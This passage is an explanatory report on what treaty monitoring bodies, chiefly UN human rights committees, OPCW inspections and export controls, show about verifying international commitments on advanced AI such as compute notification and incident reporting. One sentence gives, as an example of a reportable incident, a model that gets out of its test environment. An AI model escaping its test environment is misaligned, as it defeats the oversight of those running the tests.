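# What treaty monitoring bodies show about verifying commitments on advanced AI

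## What a monitoring body does and which AI commitments it might check

A treaty monitoring body tracks whether states keep the promises they made in an international agreement. The practice is about a century old. The constitution of the International Labour Organization, signed in 1919, required member states to report every year on how they applied labour conventions. Today UN committees read government reports on torture and racial discrimination, inspectors visit chemical plants, and export officials ask whether a machine tool is still in the factory that ordered it. Governments have begun to make promises to one another about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and it is unclear which of these methods, if any, would reveal a broken promise.

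Promises between rivals are worth little without a way to check them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. On this view, checking can at least partly replace trust, and the quality of the checking limits how much two rivals can sensibly promise.

### From a promise to a consequence

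Any system for checking promises links a commitment, information about what the party then does, a judgement on that information, and a consequence. Monitoring means collecting information about what a state or company does under a commitment. Verification means judging from that information, including evidence the monitored party does not fully control, whether the party is keeping the commitment. Enforcement is what others do to a party that has broken its commitment, such as imposing sanctions or suspending its voting rights. A committee that has only a government's own account can monitor, and can catch contradictions in the account, but it cannot verify that the government is keeping its commitment.

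Syria's case shows that monitoring and verification can succeed even when enforcement is weak. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, gathered evidence about attacks in the country (monitoring) and concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons (verification). *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) describes the limited enforcement that followed: the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but tougher measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto and backed Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose nuclear safeguards are the most cited model for AI, has the same limit, since it inspects and judges compliance but leaves punishment to the Security Council and individual states.

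Monitoring can also fail earlier, when states submit reports but the monitoring body barely reads them. In 1956 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked all member states to report every three years on how they were putting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into practice. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) reports that 41 states, exactly half, answered in the first round, and 67, over 80 percent, in the second. But the UN's Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review, and after a reform in 1965 the sub-commission that received them generally failed to read them. A register of AI projects would probably fail in the same way if it had no staff to study the entries.

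### Three families of monitoring body

The UN human rights treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, one for each of the nine core human rights treaties. Every country has joined at least one of these treaties. Each government periodically submits a state report describing how it carries out the treaty. Civil society groups may send shadow reports, which supplement or contradict the official one. The committee questions the government's delegation and then publishes non-binding findings and recommendations, called concluding observations. An ordinary review relies on documents and conversation, usually in Geneva, and does not include a visit to the country.

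The OPCW, by contrast, employs inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each state submits declarations, which are formal lists of the materials, facilities and activities that the treaty covers, including any stocks of chemical weapons and its yearly progress in destroying them. Inspectors compare these lists with what they find. Routine inspections are visits to declared sites and require no suspicion of wrongdoing. A member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. This is the only one of the three families in which a permanent international staff regularly takes its own measurements.

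Export-control regimes are political arrangements, not treaties. Governments whose companies make sensitive goods agree on common lists of what to control, and each government applies the lists through its own licensing law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, does this for conventional arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses; similar groups cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. None of these groups has inspectors of its own. National officials do the checking, and they can refuse a licence or carry out an end-use check. This is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as the buyer said. The party being checked is therefore often a company that signed a purchase contract but never agreed to any treaty. National export controls already apply to AI chips. According to AsiaOne's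 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under a US licence in November 2026 was the H200, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called second-tier.

### How much rests on self-reporting

Most international monitoring is lighter than the OPCW's. Even in arms control, self-reporting is the most intrusive form of monitoring in 85 of 227 agreements, or about 37 percent, according to a 2014 dissertation by the political scientist Jane Vaynman that Creamer and Simmons cite. For treaties in general, they cite Barbara Koremenos's 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, which examines a random sample of treaties deposited with the UN. A little over half of these rely on self-monitoring, surveillance by third parties, or both. About 40 percent have no monitoring provisions, and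 the share among human rights agreements is 41 percent.

These figures are counts of treaty texts. They give a minor agreement between two neighbours the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a clause requiring reports does not show that states submit them. The other 142 arms-control agreements do not necessarily all provide for inspections, and some may have no monitoring. Koremenos's sample also leaves out political arrangements such as the export-control regimes, because states do not deposit them as treaties. The figures still give a rough base rate. If negotiators followed past practice, an AI agreement would most likely require reports or have no monitoring at all. When the stakes are high, negotiators sometimes add inspections by an international body or by other states, and Creamer and Simmons give the chemical weapons treaty as an example.

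Self-reporting is also harder to enforce between states than within one. A national regulator can usually punish a company that hides a violation, but an international body can do very little to a government that sends no report, and has to rely on persuasion and peer pressure. Even a legal duty to report does not guarantee informative reports. When the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies to disclose whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo, companies typically answered in their early reports that they could not tell. The duty still had some effect, because certain companies began tracing their supplies and auditors learned to certify sources as free of conflict minerals. An AI developer facing a new duty to report might well start by saying truthfully that it does not know, which would be of no use to the monitoring body.

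### Training, AI chips and compute

Some proposals would have an international agency monitor AI hardware much as the IAEA monitors uranium. The idea depends on the hardware needed to train a model. During training, software processes very large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. This takes more arithmetic than ordinary processors can do in a useful time, so developers connect thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, in data centres. The amount of calculation is usually called "compute", and engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

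A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission.

An outsider can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model, by multiplying four quantities:

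total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months. A monitor who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can therefore rule out, with some confidence, training runs too large to have been done there in that time. The monitor cannot tell from this information whether the chips were training a new model or, for example, answering customers' requests to an old one.

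### Four sample commitments

Four simplified commitments, labelled A to D, serve to test the methods.

- **A: notify training runs above a compute threshold.** A developer, or its government, tells a monitor about every such run. A breach is an undeclared run, or a declared one with its size understated.
- **B: test models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results.** The tests might measure how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A developer can break this promise by not testing, by testing feebly, or by releasing the model regardless of what the tests found.
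- **C: report serious incidents by a deadline.** An incident might be a model that gets out of its test environment, or an attack carried out with a model's help. A breach is silence or delay.
- **D: refrain from a prohibited use.** The promise concerns what people do with a model, whoever trained it and however large it is.

Commitments C and D have close parallels in recent diplomacy between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). By November the plan also included something related to commitment B. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue in which the two sides would share methods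 for testing models as well as create the alert channel. To count as commitment C, the channel would need a definition of a serious incident, a deadline and a named recipient. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The parallel to D came from a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. A monitor would need to know which one the leaders made, and what "involved" requires of the human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,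 reported a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

None of this is verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and Bessent described no means of checking the November agreement. As of early December 2026, no international agreement on AI, between these two countries or any others, appears to provide for verification in the sense defined above. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on states' own reports. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries.

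Researchers are still working out what an agreement with verification would contain. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

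### Five questions to ask of any method

The kinds of conduct a monitoring body might check leave different traces. A chemical plant has pipework, waste and residues that an inspector can sample. A training run of the size in commitment A needs a building full of chips and weeks of heavy electricity use. A forbidden use under commitment D may leave only a few log entries on the user's own computers, and an inspector can't tell from a bomb crater whether an officer approved the strike.

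A monitor can look for violations itself or wait for those affected to complain. Political scientists call the first approach a police patrol and the second a fire alarm. World trade law relies mostly on fire alarms, because a company that loses sales to an illegal tariff has a strong reason to report it. This approach might sometimes work for commitment C, when an incident has victims outside the developer. For commitment B, the first evidence nearly always comes from the developer, which built the model and often runs the tests on it.

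A monitor can rely much more on an interested party's evidence if it can check that evidence on the spot. An OPCW inspector can compare a declaration with the equipment in the room, while a human rights committee hearing a delegation in Geneva cannot immediately visit the prison under discussion. For AI, checking on the spot could mean entering a data centre and counting chips, or running fresh tests on a model. Either would bring outsiders close to commercial and military secrets, so the terms of access would be hard to negotiate.

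If developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computation, a threshold written into commitment A will miss models that its drafters meant to cover. How quickly the threshold can be revised depends partly on the kind of agreement. Amending a treaty can require ratification in dozens of countries, whereas members of an export-control regime can revise a list by agreeing among themselves, though one reluctant member may be enough to hold up a revision.

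Monitoring bodies also differ in whether a state can block a finding or the penalties that might follow. A government under review by a human rights treaty body has no vote on the concluding observations, which states may tolerate partly because the observations do not bind them. Elsewhere a state may be able to keep inspectors out, stop a body from reaching or publishing a conclusion, or prevent any serious penalty after a conclusion is reached, as Russia did for Syria. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so an AI agreement that left penalties to the Council would let either of them veto measures against itself.

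## State reports and expert review under human rights treaties

Niger submitted the first state report under a UN human rights treaty in January 1970, to the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. Creamer and Simmons describe how that committee's treaty became the model for nearly all later ones. State reporting does not require inspectors or access to secret sites, so governments accept it fairly easily. Its record now covers more than fifty years.

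### One reporting cycle

A state that joins a human rights treaty must submit an initial report within one or two years and periodic reports after that. The interval between periodic reports ranges from two years under the racial discrimination convention to eight under the covenant on civil and political rights. Each report covers laws, court decisions and administrative measures, and the government decides what to include.

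The report goes to a committee of 10 to 23 unpaid experts, whom the member states nominate and elect for four-year terms. The committee reads the report alongside other material, including shadow reports, and sends the government a list of issues, which contains written questions about missing information, doubtful claims and earlier recommendations that the government seems to have ignored. Much of the checking happens at this stage. A member of the committee on economic and social rights said at a June 2026 meeting of the committees' chairs that preparing the list is almost a state review in itself, because members have to go through all the literature on the country (United Nations, *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, 2026).

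The committee then meets a delegation of officials from the country in Geneva. They hold two or three three-hour sessions, which leaves six to nine hours to discuss the country's whole record under the treaty. The head of the delegation makes a statement. A committee member assigned to the country then describes the gaps in the report and the places where national law departs from the treaty, and the other members ask questions. Officials answer on the spot or promise to reply in writing. Committees routinely invite the officials, who have no duty to attend.

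The committee then publishes its concluding observations, a step committees began taking only in the 1990s. For two decades before that, governments reported and answered questions, but no committee stated a collective view of what it had heard. In 1980, most members of the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, favoured commenting on individual reports. A bloc coordinated by the Soviet Union objected that this would interfere in states' internal affairs, and it kept the committees from judging individual countries until the 1990s.

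Follow-up is the weakest part of the cycle. Most committees pick a few urgent recommendations and ask the state for a written account of progress, usually within one to three years. The Human Rights Committee grades the replies from A, for largely satisfactory, to E, for measures that go against the recommendation. A bad grade has no consequence beyond publication. States are supposed to answer the remaining recommendations point by point in their next periodic report.

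### Questions before the report

Most committees have at some point offered a simplified reporting procedure, in which the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers count as its report. The Committee against Torture introduced the procedure, and in 2014 the UN General Assembly encouraged all the committees to use it. Under the ordinary procedure, a government can write at length about its new laws and say little about its prisons. The simplified procedure lets the committee choose the subjects, and it saves a round of paperwork.

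Committee members disagree about whether the simplified procedure works. At the June 2026 meeting, a member of the Committee against Torture said that it had made the dialogue more technical and more substantive. A member of the racial discrimination committee wanted to scrap it. He argued that his committee already uses its last concluding observations to tell the state what to write and when to send it. If the report then goes unreviewed for years, the committee adds a brief list of themes shortly before the dialogue. He found this simpler than the simplified procedure, and the United Nations secretariat's figures partly support him. The procedure was meant partly to draw in more reports, but the number received, including those submitted under it, has fallen sharply since 2019. Another member pointed out that the pandemic accounts for some of the fall. The long queue may also contribute,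 since a government has little reason to hurry a report that nobody will read for four or five years.

The new procedure also moves work from governments to the committees, which have to research a country before it has sent them anything. Several committees no longer have the resources to do this. The committee on economic and social rights has stopped offering the procedure, and the racial discrimination committee offers it only to states whose reports are long overdue. Governments that report on time told the secretariat that they feel penalised because they have to write longer reports.

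If a state does not submit a report, a committee can review it anyway. The committee uses whatever other information it has, invites a delegation, and publishes its observations even if no delegation attends. Without this power, a government could avoid review by not reporting. In 2024 and 2025, all the committees together used it once.

### Late reports

The United Nations' *Respect par les États parties de leurs obligations* (2024), a secretariat note, gives the fullest count of overdue reports. On 31 December 2023, 54 of 197 parties, or 27 percent, had no overdue reports. The other 143 owed 208 initial and 275 periodic reports, 483 in total. When an initial report is overdue, the committee has never received the government's own account of how it carries out that treaty. Reporting had improved, since the number of parties with no overdue reports never rose above 37 between 2015 and 2022.

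These figures make governments' reporting look slightly more punctual than it is, because a report stops counting as overdue once it arrives, even if it is ten years late. The rates also vary widely between treaties, according to the secretariat's figures for the eight treaties with a regular reporting cycle.

| Treaty | Periodic report due every | Overdue reports, end of 2023 | Overdue reports per 100 parties | Questions first by default in 2023? |
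|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women | 4 years | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Civil and political rights | 8 years | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Migrant workers | 5 years | 8 | 14 | Yes |
| Disability | 4 years | 41 | 22 | No |
| Rights of the child | 5 years | 62 | 32 | No (yes from January 2024) |
| Racial discrimination | 2 years | 84 | 46 | No |
| Torture | 4 years | 81 | 47 | No, though many states use it |
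| Economic, social and cultural rights | 5 years | 81 | 47 | No |

(The other 98 overdue reports fall under two protocols on children and the convention on enforced disappearances.)

Asking questions first probably changes how overdue reports are counted, rather than getting reports in on time. A state that accepts the procedure gets a new deadline, which runs from the committee's questions, and its old overdue report is no longer listed in the table. The secretariat warns that its data may not match the position of such states. By June 2026 it was telling the chairs that states were missing the new one-year deadline at the Human Rights Committee, and that a large number of reports to the women's rights committee had not come in either. Anyone designing a compliance statistic for AI developers would face the same problem, because a monitor that can reset deadlines can improve its figures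 without receiving any more reports.

The most overdue reports are decades late. Liberia's initial report on racial discrimination was due in December 1977 and was still missing in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Status of submission of reports by States Parties* (2025). States that fall far behind may combine several overdue reports in one document. In 2019 Afghanistan filed its second to sixteenth periodic reports together, the earliest of them due in 1986. The Taliban overthrew the government that wrote the document in 2021, and by 2025 the committee had still not reviewed it.

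Even states that report on time can wait years for a review. Cyprus and Kuwait submitted their reports in 2019, a year before they were due, and both were still waiting in September 2025. At that point the committee had 41 states' reports awaiting review and had scheduled six of them for its next session.

### The queue

Across all the committees, 316 reports were waiting for review on 30 June 2025, according to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025). OHCHR is the High Commissioner's office, which provides the committees' staff. In the first six months of that year the committees had reviewed 48 reports. At that speed the queue would take

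316 ÷ 48 ≈ 6.6 half-years, or about 3.3 years

to clear, provided that no new report arrived. The true pace was slower, because the committees then lost their third session of the year. For 2026 the secretariat expected about 86 reviews in all, which would stretch the same queue to 3.7 years. This agrees well with the estimate in ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) that clearing the backlog would take almost four years, against two in 2023. (ISHR, the International Service for Human Rights, is a Geneva organisation that follows the committees.)

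The committees received 97 new reports in 2023, down from an average of 129 a year up to 2017. If they continued to receive 97 a year and reviewed 86, the backlog would grow by 11 reports a year.

The committees don't have the capacity to review every state on schedule, so the system depends on some governments not submitting the reports they promised. If all 143 late governments had sent in their missing reports at once, the queue would have more than doubled. The eight treaties in the table had 1,332 memberships between them at the end of 2023. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee adopted a fixed eight-year timetable, and the chairs want one for every committee. Reviewing each membership once in eight years would take about 167 reviews a year, nearly twice the 86 expected for 2026. At the 2026 rate, a full round would take more than 15 years. The secretariat's estimates, which also assume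 that every state reports, ranged from 10 to 22 years depending on the committee. ISHR's later figure for the longest gap between reviews was 14 years.

Delays this long would make this kind of review unusable for some AI commitments. The site with 10,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, so a committee that reached the notification four years later would be reviewing a run that was long finished. The deadline in commitment C is meant to get incidents reported quickly, and a backlog of even a few weeks at the receiving end would defeat that purpose.

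### The funding crisis

The backlog is old, but it has jumped recently because the UN is short of cash. The committees depend on the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions. The UN has little in reserve, so it cuts spending when governments pay late. According to the secretariat, the committees lost 40 percent of their meeting time in 2025 and were set to lose 43 percent in 2026. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) reports a statement by 185 civil society organisations that the 2025 cut led to roughly 30 percent fewer reviews. For 2026, ISHR counts 51 postponed reviews and more than 100 postponed decisions on complaints from individuals.

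The Human Rights Committee lost a session in both 2025 and 2026. The CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee* records the first gap, when the committee did not meet between July 2025 and March 2026. The women's rights committee held only eight dialogues with states in 2026 and had 31 reports awaiting review. The Committee on the Rights of the Child reviewed 24 states in 2024 but only 15 in 2026.

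Staff cuts will outlast the cancelled sessions. UN budget decisions removed 18 of the posts that support the committees, a 16 percent reduction from 2025, according to *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by Amnesty International and other advocacy groups. In June 2026 the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule to ease the cash shortage, but Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) found that severe funding problems remained. A draft resolution on the committees was before the Assembly that November. According to ISHR, it repeated commitments from two years earlier and added no new measures.

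The committees' problems began before the cash ran out. In 2014 the General Assembly adopted a formula that ties their meeting time to their workload. Each committee gets one week of meetings for every 2.5 state reports it is expected to receive, based on the number it received over the previous four years, and each week is supposed to come with a fixed amount of staff time. The formula worked as intended only from 2015 to 2017. Since then governments have approved the weeks but not enough staff to use them.

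The formula also has the perverse effect of discouraging reports, without any state needing to plan it. When a government sends no report, the committee receives fewer reports and so gets less meeting time in future. The queue then grows, which gives other governments a reason not to report.

Nothing in the record suggests that a particular state withheld money to escape a particular review, and the secretariat spread the cuts evenly across the committees and their types of work. Amnesty and its co-signatories do blame political pressure from states that dislike spending on the committees, but they are campaigning for a larger budget. The funding crisis does show that a monitor can keep its legal powers and still lose close to half its working time, without any government having to vote against monitoring.

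An AI monitor with the same kind of budget would be even more exposed. At the June meeting, the chair noted that two countries account for 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. These are the United States and China, which would also be the main targets of any serious AI agreement. A cash reserve covering a year or two of work would protect a monitor against late payment, but it would not help much if a large contributor decided to stop paying. For that case, the agreement would need another source of money, such as a fee on each notified training run.

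### Whether reporting changes conduct

The best statistical evidence finds a benefit, which is a little surprising given all this. Creamer and Simmons have published one study of the Convention against Torture and another of the women's rights convention. In both, they test whether states that have gone through more rounds of reporting and review go on to score better on the rights concerned. They count accumulated rounds because a single report would hardly be expected to change much. More rounds went with fewer violations of physical integrity, a category that includes torture, in the first study and with less discrimination against women in the second.

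Creamer and Simmons propose four ways in which reporting could have this effect. Officials who repeatedly explain themselves to experts may come to accept the experts' standards (elite socialisation). Ministries that have to produce figures learn to collect them, and sometimes discover problems (learning and capacity building). Journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians get a published document to use against the government (domestic mobilisation). National and regional courts cite the committees' observations in their judgments (law development). Creamer and Simmons show that the conditions for each are present. For example, reports have become more thorough and more candid, and local media cover the reviews. But they do not test whether any of the four causes the effect, so it is not yet known which one is responsible.

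Oona Hathaway, a law professor then at Yale, had reached a much gloomier result in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. Once she controlled for other influences, though, ratification was linked to no clear improvement, and in a number of cases to worse practices than otherwise expected. She explained this by arguing that joining a treaty is an easy way to express commitment, and that where nobody enforces the promise, joining can relieve pressure for real change.

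Critics answered on several grounds. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued in 2003 that ratification is one moment in a long process, so a comparison based on that date may miss most of the effect. Beth Simmons, in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found that treaties did help, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where citizens had a reason to use the treaty and some freedom to do so. Christopher Fariss questioned the data. Scores for torture and similar abuses come largely from researchers who read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and both organizations have searched more thoroughly and applied stricter standards over the decades. A country whose conduct improves slowly can therefore keep the same score or even get a worse one. When Fariss corrected for this in 2018, the relationship between ratification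 and conduct became positive.

The dispute is narrower than it looks because Hathaway studied the effect of joining a treaty, while Creamer and Simmons studied the effect of repeated review on members. Both sets of findings could hold if joining achieves very little on its own but repeated review achieves something.

The harder problem for Creamer and Simmons is that states choose whether to report. If governments that respect rights are also more likely to report, reporting will go together with better rights even if it has no effect. Creamer and Simmons partly answer this by noting that reporting states start out no better on rights than the others. That addresses fixed differences between governments, but it does not fully address timing. A reforming government might win an election, train its police, and clear its predecessor's backlog of reports in the same year. Its rights record would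 then improve after it reported, though the reports may have had no part in the improvement. Statistical controls can remove stable differences between countries and measured changes, but they can't easily remove a change in a government's intentions. The evidence makes a modest benefit from repeated review more likely than not, but it is much weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

It also comes from years when reviews were more frequent than they are now. If the benefit depends on repetition, a gap of 14 years or more between reviews would probably remove much of it.

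### Improving conduct is not detecting violations

None of these studies measured how many violations the committees find. That would require an independent list of violations in each country, which a researcher could use to check how many the committee had identified and how many of those it had learned of from the government's report. The committees could find few violations even if Creamer and Simmons are right, because their mechanisms do not require the committee to uncover anything. For example, a ministry can learn from gathering its own statistics even if no committee expert ever spots a false one.

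Whether a state is up to date with its reports is a bad guide to its human rights conduct. At the end of 2023, Belarus, Russia and Turkmenistan had no overdue reports, while Canada had four overdue periodic reports and Germany had one. Yet in 2025, according to OHCHR, Belarus was among the countries for which the UN Human Rights Council had set up independent investigative bodies.

Committees make findings about specific violations when an individual complains. At its session in mid-2025, the Human Rights Committee decided 26 complaints on their merits and found a violation in 25, according to the CCPR Centre. This rate doesn't show how common violations are, since people with weak cases seldom get a decision on the merits. But in each case, someone outside the government had presented specific facts of a kind that periodic reports rarely contain.

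The distinction determines how useful a reporting system would be for the sample AI commitments. Under commitment B, a duty to describe dangerous-capability tests every year could push a developer with no testing team to create one, much as reporting pushes ministries to collect statistics. The same duty would do little to expose a developer that ran the tests, disliked the results and left them out. Existing reports by AI developers already raise this problem. Reporting would work less well for commitment A, because even an expert who reads the declarations closely will find no trace of an undeclared training run. Under commitment D, a government would be reporting on its own armed forces, and the committee would need a witness, a leaked document or a log to have any evidence to raise with the delegation.

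## Evidence from outside the government

A committee needs other sources to learn what a government left out of its report. Human rights bodies have four main channels for this. Civil society groups send shadow reports, victims file complaints, committees open confidential inquiries, and members of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a UN body of 25 experts, visit prisons and other places of detention. The channels differ considerably in what the state must agree to beforehand.

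| Channel | Who can start it | Consent needed from the state | What the evidence must show | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow report | Any civil society group | None beyond joining the treaty | No fixed test | Questions to the government, sometimes a published concern |
| Individual complaint | A victim, or someone with the victim's written consent | Separate acceptance of the procedure | A specific violation of the victim's own rights | A published decision |
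| Confidential inquiry | The committee, using information from anyone | Acceptance of the procedure, with few exceptions; further consent for a country visit | Reliable signs of grave or systematic violations | Findings sent to the state; the full report is public only if the state agrees |
| Detention visit | The Subcommittee, following its own programme | Ratification of a separate protocol | Nothing; no suspicion is needed | Confidential recommendations, published if the state asks |

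### Shadow reports

Shadow reports are the easiest channel to use because a government that has joined a treaty cannot stop the committee from reading them. In 2023 the committees received 1,281 outside documents for their reviews, compared with 97 state reports, according to the United Nations secretariat's note on overdue reports. Not all of the outside documents were shadow reports, since the total includes papers from UN agencies and from national human rights institutions, which are public bodies meant to be independent of the government.

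Groups that submit shadow reports do not have to prove their claims, and committee members can rarely test them. Members therefore often write in their observations that they are "concerned by reports" of a practice, without finding that the practice exists.

Groups can also brief committee members in person, which lets the members ask how a group knows what it claims. Amnesty International and its co-signatories count 94 civil society participants at the Human Rights Committee's sessions in 2025, down from 220 in 2024. That is a 57 percent drop, but part of it is due to the cancelled session, which left two sessions in 2025 compared with three in 2024. Average attendance per session fell 36 percent, from about 73 to 47. At the Committee against Torture, 111 organisations took part in private briefings in 2023 and 65 in 2025.

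Since January 2024, civil society groups have been unable to brief the committees online during formal sessions. People who travel to Geneva often need a Swiss visa, and GATE's *Upholding human rights and participation* (2026), a joint submission by such groups, describes visas that arrived after the session had started because the UN confirmed the dates so late. Some committees have since held virtual meetings with outside groups as a stopgap, according to TB-Net's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). Groups can still send written reports, so the committees have probably lost less information than the attendance figures suggest. They have mainly lost the chance to question the people who wrote the reports.

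### Individual complaints

A complaint covers much less ground than a shadow report and has to meet stricter conditions. According to a United Nations fact sheet (2013), the complainant must be personally affected, so nobody can challenge a policy in the abstract, and must normally have taken the case as far as it will go in the national courts. The committee also rejects complaints that do not describe the facts in enough detail. ISHR adds that complaints cannot be anonymous. A complainant can ask the committee to leave their name out of the published decision, but the government will know who complained.

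The government usually has six months to respond, and the complainant can comment on its answer. If the government ignores several reminders, the committee decides the case on the complainant's information alone. Any monitor could use a rule like this, because a state then gains nothing by withholding its evidence.

The procedure is slow. On 30 June 2025, according to OHCHR, 1,530 complaints were pending, and the committees had issued 210 decisions in the previous six months. At that speed they would need

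1,530 ÷ 210 ≈ 7.3 half-years, or about 3.6 years

to clear the queue, even if nobody filed another complaint. The funding formula makes this worse. It provides 1.3 hours of meeting time for each registered complaint, according to Amnesty and its co-signatories, and nothing for the work before registration, which takes 6.8 hours on average. A committee can act faster when someone faces irreparable harm. It can ask the state to hold off on an execution or a deportation while it considers the case, and it needs only several working days to process such a request.

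For AI the bigger problem is consent. Neither the United States nor China has accepted any of the committees' complaints procedures.

### Confidential inquiries

An inquiry deals with a pattern of abuse, so it does not need a named victim. Anyone can send the information that prompts one. ISHR's *Engaging in inquiries* explains that six committees have the power to open inquiries and that states can usually refuse to accept this power. It lists 14 states that have opted out of inquiries under the torture convention, including China, Israel, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Committee on Enforced Disappearances is an exception and can open an inquiry into any state that has joined its treaty.

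If the committee finds the information reliable, it may invite the government to comment and then assign members to investigate. They can visit the country only if the government agrees. The committee sends its findings to the government, which has six months to respond, as ISHR's *Treaty Body Steps of an inquiry procedure* sets out. The process takes two to four years on average, and each committee runs one inquiry at a time. The process is confidential, which presumably makes governments more willing to cooperate but also means that the people who supplied the evidence hear almost nothing about what happened to it.

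### Detention visits, and a refusal in Australia

Of the methods used in the human rights system, detention visits most resemble the inspection of a chemical plant. A state consents to them once, in advance, by ratifying the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002). The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture may then choose which places to visit, see all information about the treatment of detainees and interview them without witnesses. A state can object to a particular visit only for urgent reasons that temporarily prevent it, such as serious disorder in the prison. Officials may not punish anyone for information given to the Subcommittee, "whether true or false", so a prisoner does not need proof before speaking.

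The Subcommittee seldom gets to use these strong powers. It planned eight visits for 2025 but could afford only four, during which its members spoke to more than 900 people in over 100 places of detention, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). The protocol has 96 parties, so visiting each one once would take 24 years at four visits a year. The protocol partly makes up for this by requiring each party to set up a national body with similar access. By the end of 2025, the Subcommittee had sent governments 95 reports, 58 of which were public.

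Australia ratified the protocol in December 2017. Four members of the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture arrived on 16 October 2022 for a twelve-day visit. The Subcommittee's *Visit to Australia undertaken from 16 to 23 October 2022* (2023) reports that New South Wales, the most populous state, kept the members out of every place of detention except the federal immigration centres, and that Queensland refused them access to closed psychiatric and forensic units. Delays at other sites made them less confident in their findings, and the list of sites Australia supplied lacked correct addresses and figures on detainees.

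The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspended its visit after a week. In a statement reproduced in Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022), the head of the delegation called the obstruction a "clear breach" of the protocol. The federal government did not defend the refusal. In *Suspension of visit by UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture*, Attorney-General Dreyfus (2022) called the decision by New South Wales disappointing. According to Rappler, the state said that its jails met high standards and that Australia was a sovereign country.

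In November the Subcommittee asked Australia for assurances of full access by 31 January 2023. Australia did not provide them, and on 17 February the Subcommittee ended the visit. In its report, which Australia allowed it to publish that December, the Subcommittee criticises what its members did see, including the routine use of handcuffs and shackles on children. The refusal embarrassed Australia abroad, but it also kept conditions in New South Wales prisons out of the report.

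The Subcommittee resumed suspended visits to Azerbaijan and Ukraine, but an interrupted visit to Rwanda ended in 2018 without a report, according to UTS's *UN torture prevention team halts Australian visit* (2022).

Australia had consented to inspections, but its national government did not run the prisons. Almost five years after ratifying the protocol, Australia had passed no national law requiring prisons to admit inspectors. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if national governments signed it and private companies owned the data centres and the models. Before the first visit, governments would need to pass laws requiring those companies to admit inspectors.

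### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is a region in north-west China and the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. None of the channels that need a state's separate consent was open there, because China had not accepted individual complaints, had opted out of torture inquiries and had not joined the Optional Protocol. The racial discrimination committee has no inquiry procedure. But it was due to review China in August 2018, for the first time in nine years, and it could read whatever outsiders sent.

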